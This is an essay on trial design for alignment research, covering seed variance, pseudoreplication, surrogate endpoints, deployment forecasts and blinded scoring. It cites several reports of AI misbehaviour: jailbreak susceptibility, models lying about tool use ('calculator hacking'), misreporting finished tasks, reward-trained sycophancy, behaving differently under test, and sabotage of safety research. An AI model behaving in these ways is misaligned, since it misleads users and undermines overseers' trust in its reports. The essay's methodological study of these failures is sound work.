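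The two arms were still imperfectly matched. Lowet and Kurzeja chose the training settings using only constitutional documents, and used a held-out set of those documents to decide when to stop training in both arms. All six constitutional runs (three seeds for each of two kinds of add-on) made the maximum 16 passes through the data, while all six placebo runs stopped early. The arms therefore differed in tuning and compute. The placebo documents also avoided conflicts between people, so the effect could have come from exposure to dilemmas rather than from the constitution's way of resolving them.

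Training a comparison model on documents with the same subject matter but the opposite lesson can separate these explanations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes such an experiment, using documents from Tice and colleagues and a model similar to o4-mini. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones. A third copy skipped midtraining.

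On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the models ranked as expected. On the chat tests, the models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high as the model trained on neither, and on one test the model trained on documents about misbehaviour outscored the one trained on documents about good behaviour. Averaged over tests of AI agents, the three models did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. With only one run per arm, some of these differences could be due to chance.

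### How much identical training runs differ

The random seed of a training run usually sets the model's initial values, the order of the examples, or both. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 45 new pretraining runs of small models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training was mostly consistent, but a few runs were outliers.

Safety scores can vary between runs of the same training procedure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes five models that received the same further training with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, although some of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of one procedure on a model with 35 billion parameters. Their scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, which was larger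 than the effect of any change to the data or training procedure that the study tested. The same runs agreed perfectly on whether the model reasoned in Greek, so researchers have to estimate the variation separately for each outcome.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined which stage of training the variation comes from. They started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

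The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the pretraining run is 16% to 59%. The pretraining run had even more influence on which jailbreak prompts worked. The prompt-by-prompt correlation between two models' results was 0.984 if they shared a base model, 0.811 if they shared only a dataset, and 0.779 if they shared neither. A developer that patches the jailbreaks found in one model may therefore learn little about which ones will work on its next model, even if the data stay the same.

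### Ten thousand prompts, but only one model

Many alignment studies train one model per arm and test each on thousands of prompts. Treating those answers as independent evidence about the technique is pseudoreplication, the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Taking one patient's blood pressure 10,000 times gives a precise figure for that patient but doesn't show how a drug affects other people. Similarly, testing each model on 10,000 prompts can show that the two models differ, but not that the two techniques do.

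The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of prompts per model, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in answers that comes from differences between training runs. With m = 10,000 and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01 = 100.99. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000 / 100.99, or about 99 independent observations per model.

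Adding more prompts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the ICC, which is 100 here. The effective number is 91 with 1,000 prompts and just under 100 with a million.

Even an ICC of 0.01 can matter. Suppose models affirm a delusion in 10% of test conversations written to invite one. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome at that rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With an ICC of 0.01, 1% of this variance, or 0.0009, is between training runs. The standard deviation between runs is therefore √0.0009 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

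Suppose constitutional training does nothing, and researchers train one model with it and one without. The difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If the researchers treat all 20,000 answers as independent, they will call any gap above about 0.8 points statistically significant. They would then report a false effect about 85% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

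Tice and colleagues trained one model for each main condition. Their error bars show variation across eight question formats but not between training runs. If the standard deviation between runs were 3 points, the fall from 45% to 9% would still be far too large to attribute to chance. They also found a similar result in another model trained on both the documents about well-behaved AIs and filtered data. But the rise from 45% to 51% in the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs would be only 1.4 times the standard deviation of the difference, which chance could easily produce.

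### How many runs a comparison needs

If the ICC is the same in both arms and known from earlier work, the design effect gives a rough margin of error even for one model per arm. Otherwise researchers must train several models and treat each model's overall score as one observation. The number of runs needed per arm is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference worth detecting. The figure 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the running example's test, with runs that vary by 3 points, researchers need

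n = 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 25 ≈ 5.6

or six runs per arm. The formula assumes that they already know σ. Correcting for the need to estimate it from so few runs raises the number to seven. Detecting a 2.5-point difference would take about four times as many. A trial with live users needs a separate calculation, which a later section gives.

The number of runs needed per arm depends heavily on σ, and a small pilot study gives a poor estimate of σ. For the three runs in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The formula gives four runs per arm at the lower limit and 482 at the upper limit.

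Pairing can reduce the number. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) pairs runs so that, for each seed, every arm starts from the same initial values and reads the same text in the same order. It gives the smallest difference a study can reliably detect as roughly

2.9 × σ(paired) / √n

where σ(paired) is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs and n is the number of pairs. If pairing does nothing, σ(paired) is 4.2 in the running example, and six pairs can detect about 5 points. If pairing reduces it to 3, six pairs can detect about 3.6.

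Sharing a seed may not keep long runs similar. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice on their own hardware, using its original seed. The two new models barely agreed more with the original, or with each other, than models trained from different seeds did.

A better design applies both versions of post-training to each of several finished base models and compares the results within each one. In Chang and colleagues' data, the pretraining run accounted for about 63% of the variance among models with the same dataset (32 of the remaining 51 percentage points). If a technique works equally well on every base model, pairing removes this variance, and about five pairs could replace seven unpaired runs per arm.

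*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes training both arms of a comparison under the same eight seeds and analysing the results by training run with an exact sign-flip test. The test calculates how often a result at least as extreme would arise if the direction of each pair's difference were decided by a coin toss. If all eight pairs favour one arm, the two-sided p-value is 2/2⁸, or about 0.008. With three seeds per arm, a common choice, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, and at least six are needed to get below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

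Random assignment is still useful when the arms start from identical models, because if one arm runs first, or on newer software, that difference becomes a confounder. Researchers can avoid this by listing the seeds and machines in advance and assigning them to arms at random. They should also include every run in the analysis. In the spirit of intention-to-treat, *Credit Without Ground Truth* includes in its main analysis a run whose answer format had collapsed, and separately reports the result without it.

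### What researchers can afford to repeat

Pretraining is the hardest stage to repeat. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Seven runs in each of two arms would take 280,000 hours and cost $560,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, even though the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Repeating later stages of training takes less compute. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of base-model training. Repeating only that part from a shared starting point would take roughly a tenth of the compute, although the result would apply to only one pretraining run. Post-training a small model takes even less, and Chang and colleagues did it for 150 models. Researchers can also train add-ons like Lowet and Kurzeja's many times.

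Repeated runs of large models are expensive even at the later stages of training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters, mostly with one run per condition because more would have cost too much. The models' task was to assign ships to trading runs. Some models first trained on documents about a charter for assigning them fairly, while the control models trained on the same number of tokens on unrelated subjects. All the models then trained on examples that demonstrated only some of the charter's rules. On the rules that the examples left out, the largest model's compliance was 53% with the charter documents and 19% without. That gap is probably too large to be a seed effect, but the rise from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters could more easily be one.

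Researchers can use small models in place of large ones to find faults in a procedure, discover confounders, compare placebos and get a first estimate of the variation between runs. Some patterns also hold across small model sizes. Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run made models' weaknesses more similar at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters.

A technique that works at one model size may not work at another. Baines and colleagues also tried a model with 4 billion parameters, and the charter documents had no effect on it at any dose they tested. A trial on that model alone would have missed the technique's effect on larger models. Trials on smaller models can also show a benefit that doesn't appear in larger ones. Tice and colleagues found a benefit that survived post-training in their 6.9-billion-parameter models, but OpenAI found no comparable general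 benefit in its larger-scale experiment. OpenAI also used different post-training, so size may not be the reason.

Later training can matter as much as model size. The charter documents led the largest model that Baines and colleagues tested to follow the charter in 90% of cases where doing so conflicted with profit. When the researchers changed 2% of the later training examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. An ablation that leaves out part of a developer's real training process could miss such a reversal.

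Under GRADE, small-model results are indirect evidence about a large model, and researchers can test how well those results transfer. For the running example, they could train seven models per arm at each of two or three affordable sizes, with one arm each for the usual post-training, placebo training and constitutional training. They would use the results to write down a predicted range for the full-sized model's results, then train one or two full-sized models per arm. If the results fell outside the range, the developer could not rely on the small models. Results inside the range would strengthen the case for the technique, but only on the test the researchers had used.

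## Choosing the outcome and checking stand-in measures

Laboratory comparisons of training methods measure test scores. Most live trials of a chat model would count the model's misbehaviour rather than injuries to people, because injuries are rare and happen where the developer cannot see them. Both measures are surrogate endpoints for harm. Medicine has relied on surrogates for decades, and some have failed so badly that patients died. Medical statisticians have therefore developed tests to determine when a surrogate can replace the outcome that matters.

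### Steadier heartbeats, more deaths

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting fewer deaths. To test this, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, reports the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on one of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

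| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the risk of death, and the researchers stopped giving both early. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were equally common in the two arms, so a safety check that counted only those problems would have missed the increase in deaths.

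*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes an earlier, smaller trial whose results were a warning. Researchers randomly assigned 95 patients with suspected heart attacks to a similar drug, lorcainide, or a placebo. Among the patients they could still examine in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe irregular beats, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. By then, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers correctly concluded that lorcainide was an effective treatment for irregular heartbeats, the surrogate measure, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

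A surrogate that fails in one group of patients may not fail in another. CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result too freely to patients with other heart conditions.

### Testing a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a surrogate is valid if testing whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Researchers usually check this through four conditions, which *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* applies to a cancer trial:

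- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The surrogate predicts the true endpoint.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint.

The last condition is the demanding one. For a yes-or-no outcome it amounts to

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true endpoint, S is the surrogate and Z is the arm. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve their prediction. Encainide and flecainide broke this condition. If irregular beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, suppressing them would have reduced deaths, so the drugs must also have been doing harm by another route.

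A single trial can rarely establish the last condition. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* attributes this partly to a lack of statistical power, since a small trial may fail to detect a leftover effect of the treatment. The trial also has to measure the true endpoint, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Statisticians therefore turned to a meta-analytic test, which uses many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Each trial is plotted as a point showing the treatment's effect on each outcome. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in effects on the true endpoint that the effects on the surrogate account for. It runs from 0, where the surrogate is useless for prediction, to 1, where it predicts perfectly. Researchers can use the same graph to find the surrogate threshold effect, which is the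 smallest effect on the surrogate from which they can confidently predict a non-zero effect on the true endpoint.

Blood pressure is a well-supported surrogate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a meta-analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure brought proportionally larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Even so, they would want further evidence before using blood pressure as a surrogate for a treatment that acts on the kidney's nerves. The evidence for cancer surrogates is weaker. In a review they describe, 52% of the surrogates used in trials had a correlation of 0.7 or less between effects on the surrogate and effects on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85.

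### Why correlation within one study is not enough

A surrogate can predict outcomes well for individuals and still fail the meta-analytic test. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Those whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery went on to relapse, progress or die at less than half the rate of the other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a drug's effect on tumour disappearance barely predicted its effect on those later events (trial-level R² 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

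Confounding is one explanation. Patients with milder disease are more likely both to lose their tumours and to live longer, whatever the drug does. The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 users have a psychotic illness and that a model affirms a delusion for 200 of them. Suppose also that 10% of the ill users go into hospital, whether or not the model affirmed a delusion. Among the other 99,000 users, the model affirms a delusion for 20, and 0.1% go into hospital. About 9% of users with an affirmed delusion would then go into hospital, compared with 0.18% of everyone else, which is a fiftyfold difference. Yet a technique that eliminated every affirmation would prevent no admissions.

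Buyse and colleagues give two further explanations. The treatment may affect the true endpoint directly, as the heart drugs did, or people may respond to the surrogate in ways that change the outcome. For example, surgeons who see a tumour persist may prescribe stronger treatment, which narrows the gap in survival. A developer that sees misbehaviour rising in one arm and adds a filter there would have the same effect on a trial.

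A surrogate can also become less valid over time. In advanced bowel cancer, drugs' effects on the time until the disease progressed once predicted their effects on survival almost perfectly, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across 10 trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new treatments that patients could take after their disease had progressed. A surrogate that works for one generation of AI models may need checking again for the next.

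However, a single trial that finds a benefit on the surrogate but no significant effect on the final outcome does not refute the surrogate. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials with a valid surrogate and reports an average 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths, so many trials would show a significant benefit on the surrogate alone. CAST was stronger evidence against its surrogate because deaths clearly rose.

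### The chain from a benchmark to harm

A claim that a higher benchmark score means less harm depends on three links.

| Step | Running example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of scripted conversations in which the model affirms a delusion |
| Misbehaviour rate in use | Conversations with an affirmed delusion, per 100,000 real ones |
| Effect on the user | Firmer belief, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people |
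| Harm | Psychotic episode, hospital admission, injury |

Researchers can apply the meta-analytic test to each link, using pairs of models in place of drug trials. They would check, for instance, whether techniques that improve the benchmark score more also lower the misbehaviour rate more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this trial-level approach to tests that developers run on language-model systems before release.

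Effects on a benchmark can be a poor predictor of effects on harm even when each link between them is fairly strong. Suppose there are three links, the correlation between effects is 0.8 at each, and each step depends only on the one before it. The correlation between effects on the benchmark and effects on harm is then 0.8³, or about 0.51, which gives an R² of about 0.26.

Better benchmarks can improve only some of the steps that connect a benchmark score to what happens to users. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) separates the assumptions that researchers can check with conversation data from those that require data on what happened to people. Researchers can check the link from score to behaviour with conversation data. Test conversations cannot show whether a user was later admitted to hospital, however realistic they become.

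### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety benchmark may partly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models and compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both were higher than the average correlation between the capability tests themselves, which was 67.5%. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

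A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no alignment work, and report progress on TruthfulQA. Starting both arms from the same base model removes most of this problem, though a technique may still raise the score by making the model more knowledgeable. The score can still be a useful surrogate despite its correlation with capability, since a model that knows more may mislead fewer people. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

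Later work has found weaker correlations between capability and safety on tests of behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how prone AI agents are to unsafe actions, reports only a weak relationship with general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and had one of the worst scores. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.45 in the original 21 models but −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Models of similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them. Ren and colleagues had suggested a similar distinction between tests of a model's knowledge of ethics and tests of how it tends to behave.

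A score that is independent of capability may still fail to predict behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict it, and cites a medical study in which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real interactions.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

The most direct test of whether pre-release measurements predict behaviour in use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model and cut each off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind was the forecast. After the release, the same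 grader checked replies from live use.

Eleven of the 20 categories covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine covered behaviour such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The "mental health" category closely matches the running example, because it covers replies that mirror, reinforce or escalate delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. In total, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models released between August 2025 and March 2026.

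The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were "outcome-blinded", which is slightly weaker than a forecast made before release. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The table shows some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
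|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test made of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Both methods gave forecasts for nine categories in each of three releases, a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

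The comparison depends on few cases. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. In five of the 13 cases, only one method was right, and each time it was the simulation. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of the simulation being the right one all five times would be 1 in 32.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. A forecaster could achieve some of this correlation without simulating anything, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. The meta-analytic test is whether forecast changes match actual changes. In the published rates for the 27 cases, the correlation between these changes is about 0.6 (an R² of about 0.36). Chance variation in such rare events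 lowers this figure, so the underlying relationship may be stronger.

Williams and colleagues did not confirm their main hypothesis, that the simulation would be more accurate than a naive forecast of no change from the previous model's rates. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change that much, so they can't use the simulation only for those categories.

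The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it implied a fall from GPT-5.2's rate when the rate actually tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. New forecasts made with a corrected environment would test that explanation.

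The forecast for reinforcing delusions also got the direction of change wrong, though in this case chance could be the reason. GPT-5.2's rate of 3.5 per 100,000 came from about 200,000 conversations, which is only about seven cases.

A single model's rate of live misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts. A live trial should therefore run both arms during the same weeks.

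Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models and about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.65. For six categories linked to agents' work, such as misreporting completed tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest, probably because WildChat contains little such work. Hiding the model's written reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would usually have to, raised the average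 error on misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

Sheahan and Carroll also found that WildChat rankings of 11 models from several companies almost exactly matched those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented scenarios to look for severe misbehaviour. They admit that both methods may simply be measuring general quality. The close agreement therefore does not show that either surrogate predicts harm.

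Deployment simulation therefore gives moderate evidence that a pre-release measure can predict the misbehaviour rate in use, for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. This evidence covers only misbehaviour that the grader can recognise. If the grader misses half of the replies that affirm a user's delusion, both before and after release, the forecast will still look accurate. The method also simulates only one reply, so it may miss problems that build up over a long exchange, although early experiments with several replies did not improve the forecasts. It includes no data on users, so it cannot show how the replies affect them or whether harm follows.

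### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are run without live users. In A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users, those who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version the next day.

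None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. The tests therefore used user approval as a surrogate for benefit to users, and it failed much as irregular heartbeats had. Users may approve of a model because it is useful or because it is agreeable, but only usefulness reliably benefits them. Larger A/B tests with the same endpoint would have measured approval more precisely and supported the same decision.

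Training had weakened the surrogate further. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Once a developer trains a model on a measure, the model can learn to raise it without improving what the measure stands for. A trial's endpoint should therefore not also be a training signal.

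The parallel with CAST is limited because CAST counted deaths, whereas OpenAI did not measure harm to users. The company acted because it judged the behaviour unacceptable.

### What the October 2025 figures measured

Six months later, OpenAI announced that work with more than 170 clinicians had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses three kinds of measurement and two comparators. The updated model in each case is the version of GPT-5 released on 3 October.

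| Topic | Fall in undesired responses in live use, against August's GPT-5 | Acceptable responses on automated tests, August's GPT-5 → updated model | Fall in undesired responses as judged by clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

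The headline range comes from OpenAI's estimates for live use, which compare results before and after the update. The company published the percentage reductions without the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how many bad responses the update prevented.

The automated tests show larger gains on two of the three topics. On psychosis and mania, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded these tests, which the company built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Selecting questions that a model has failed can produce some apparent improvement through regression to the mean. That is very unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the size of the gain is not a guide to ordinary use. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

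The clinicians' judgements are closest to the running example's endpoint. They show the smallest reductions, though they compare the updated model with GPT-4o rather than August's GPT-5. Self-harm responses improved most according to the clinicians and least on the automated tests. This may mean little, because the comparators differ and there are only three topics, but it gives no reason to think that gains on the automated tests predict gains that clinicians would recognise.

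Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of responses. Two people labelling at random would agree 50% of the time if each marked half the responses undesirable, and 68% of the time if each marked a fifth. Agreement at this level can be enough to rely on an average over hundreds of responses, but a single clinician's verdict on one conversation is unreliable.

All three measurements concern what the model wrote. OpenAI reported no results on whether users became less convinced of their delusions, sought help, or avoided hospital or injury. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, explains why text cannot stand in for these outcomes. Two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. People can also deteriorate without receiving any obviously unsafe reply,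 by losing sleep, withdrawing from others and using the chatbot compulsively.

Replies that score better could make some users worse off. Morrin and colleagues point out that many chatbots respond to talk of suicide by abruptly refusing to continue, which a grader may count as safe. But ending psychotherapy prematurely tends to be associated with worse outcomes, and an unplanned disconnection from a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. This evidence comes from human services and much of it is correlational, so it does not show that chatbot refusals cause harm. It does identify a direct way for an alignment technique to harm users, which a score for unsafe text would miss.

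Morrin and colleagues recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue. They also recommend tracking these people's sleep and behaviour afterwards, and propose that consenting users donate transcripts that researchers can link to health records. Trials that measure users' outcomes could supply this missing evidence, and a later section covers them.

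### The endpoint for the running example

The primary endpoint for the running example is the outcome in its estimand, the rate of live conversations in which the model affirms a delusion. Researchers would assess whole conversations instead of final replies. The rate per conversation can differ from the rate per reply. If 5 in every 100,000 replies affirm a delusion, up to 50 in every 100,000 ten-reply conversations could contain an affirmation.

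This endpoint directly measures behaviour in use, which is what the developer's claim is about. Scripted tests and deployment simulation can help the developer decide whether a trial is worth running, but neither predicts changes in live behaviour well enough to replace one. User approval is unsuitable because people may like having their delusions affirmed.

The trial should also record outcomes that could reveal harm by another route:

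- how often the model refuses to continue, and how often users leave after it challenges a belief
- answers from a sample of consenting users about their certainty, sleep and contact with other people
- hospital admissions and self-harm among users who agree to link their health records

Most trials would be too small to detect a difference in admissions, but if they recorded admissions anyway, researchers could later pool the data and test affirmed delusions as a surrogate. Suppose ten such trials showed that the percentage fall in admissions was typically 0.4 times the percentage fall in affirmed delusions, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points for any new trial. The surrogate threshold effect, above which a fall in affirmed delusions predicts a fall in admissions even after allowing for the margin of error, would be 30%, because 0.4 × 30 = 12. Halving affirmed delusions would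 then predict a 20% fall in admissions, with a plausible range of 8% to 32%. If the margin were 25 points, the threshold would be 62.5%, and halving affirmed delusions would not be enough to conclude that a technique reduced admissions.

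## Blinding, scoring, and models that recognise a test

In the running example, clinicians decide whether a model has affirmed a delusion. If they know which replies came from the constitutionally trained model, they may judge them more kindly. Medical trials guard against this by blinding, which means hiding who received which treatment from anyone whose knowledge could affect the result.

### Who is blinded

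Four groups of people can bias a drug trial if they know which arm each patient is in, and each group has a counterpart in a trial of an alignment technique. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers.

| Drug trial | Alignment trial | What knowing the arm could change | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | The user in a live trial, the model in a laboratory test | Users may trust a model labelled "safer"; a model may behave differently in a test | Same name and appearance for both models; realistic tests |
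| Clinician | Engineers who run the models | They may fix one arm's faults sooner or re-run its failures | Coded arm names and one rule for changes |
| Assessor | LLM judge or human rater | They may score one arm leniently | Replies without identifying marks |
| Analyst | Whoever writes the analysis | They may choose exclusions that favour the technique | Arms labelled A and B until the analysis is final |

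Some of these people cannot be blinded. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, and an engineer who loads a model usually knows which one it is. Someone else can still score the results blind. Because "double-blind" doesn't specify which two groups were blinded, researchers should name them in the trial report.

### Scoring replies without knowing the arm

LLM judges have biases of their own. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites research showing that they can favour answers in a certain position, longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and that their criteria can drift as scoring goes on. If constitutional training makes replies longer, a judge that likes length will favour that arm without knowing which arm it is. A blinded scoring procedure has five steps:

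1. Remove model names, reasoning traces and stock phrases from the replies, and give each a random code. Someone outside the scoring team keeps the key.
2. Mix the arms and shuffle the order. If the judge compares pairs, show it each pair both ways round.
3. Use a judge from a model family that supplied neither arm, and fix its version and instructions in advance.
4. Have people re-score a random sample without seeing the judge's labels. The sample must include replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged.
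5. Report how often people and the judge agree, separately for each arm.

Raw agreement can look impressive when most replies are harmless, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge and the clinicians each flag 10% of replies, they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

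The arm-by-arm comparison matters because a blinded judge can still make errors at different rates in each arm. Suppose both models affirm delusions in 10% of test conversations, but the constitutional model does so in gentler language. The judge catches 80% of the usual model's affirmations and 50% of the constitutional model's, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations in both arms. The measured rates are then 9.8% and 6.8%, so the technique appears to cut the rate of affirmation by 31% when it hasn't changed it.

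In live use, false alarms are the bigger problem. A judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of conversations will produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000. If it catches 80% of real cases, true rates of 10 and 5 per 100,000 will appear as about 108 and 104. Blinded clinicians would therefore have to confirm every flagged conversation. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an LLM judge to look for models sabotaging safety research, people reviewed a subset of the flagged transcripts and found only false positives (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

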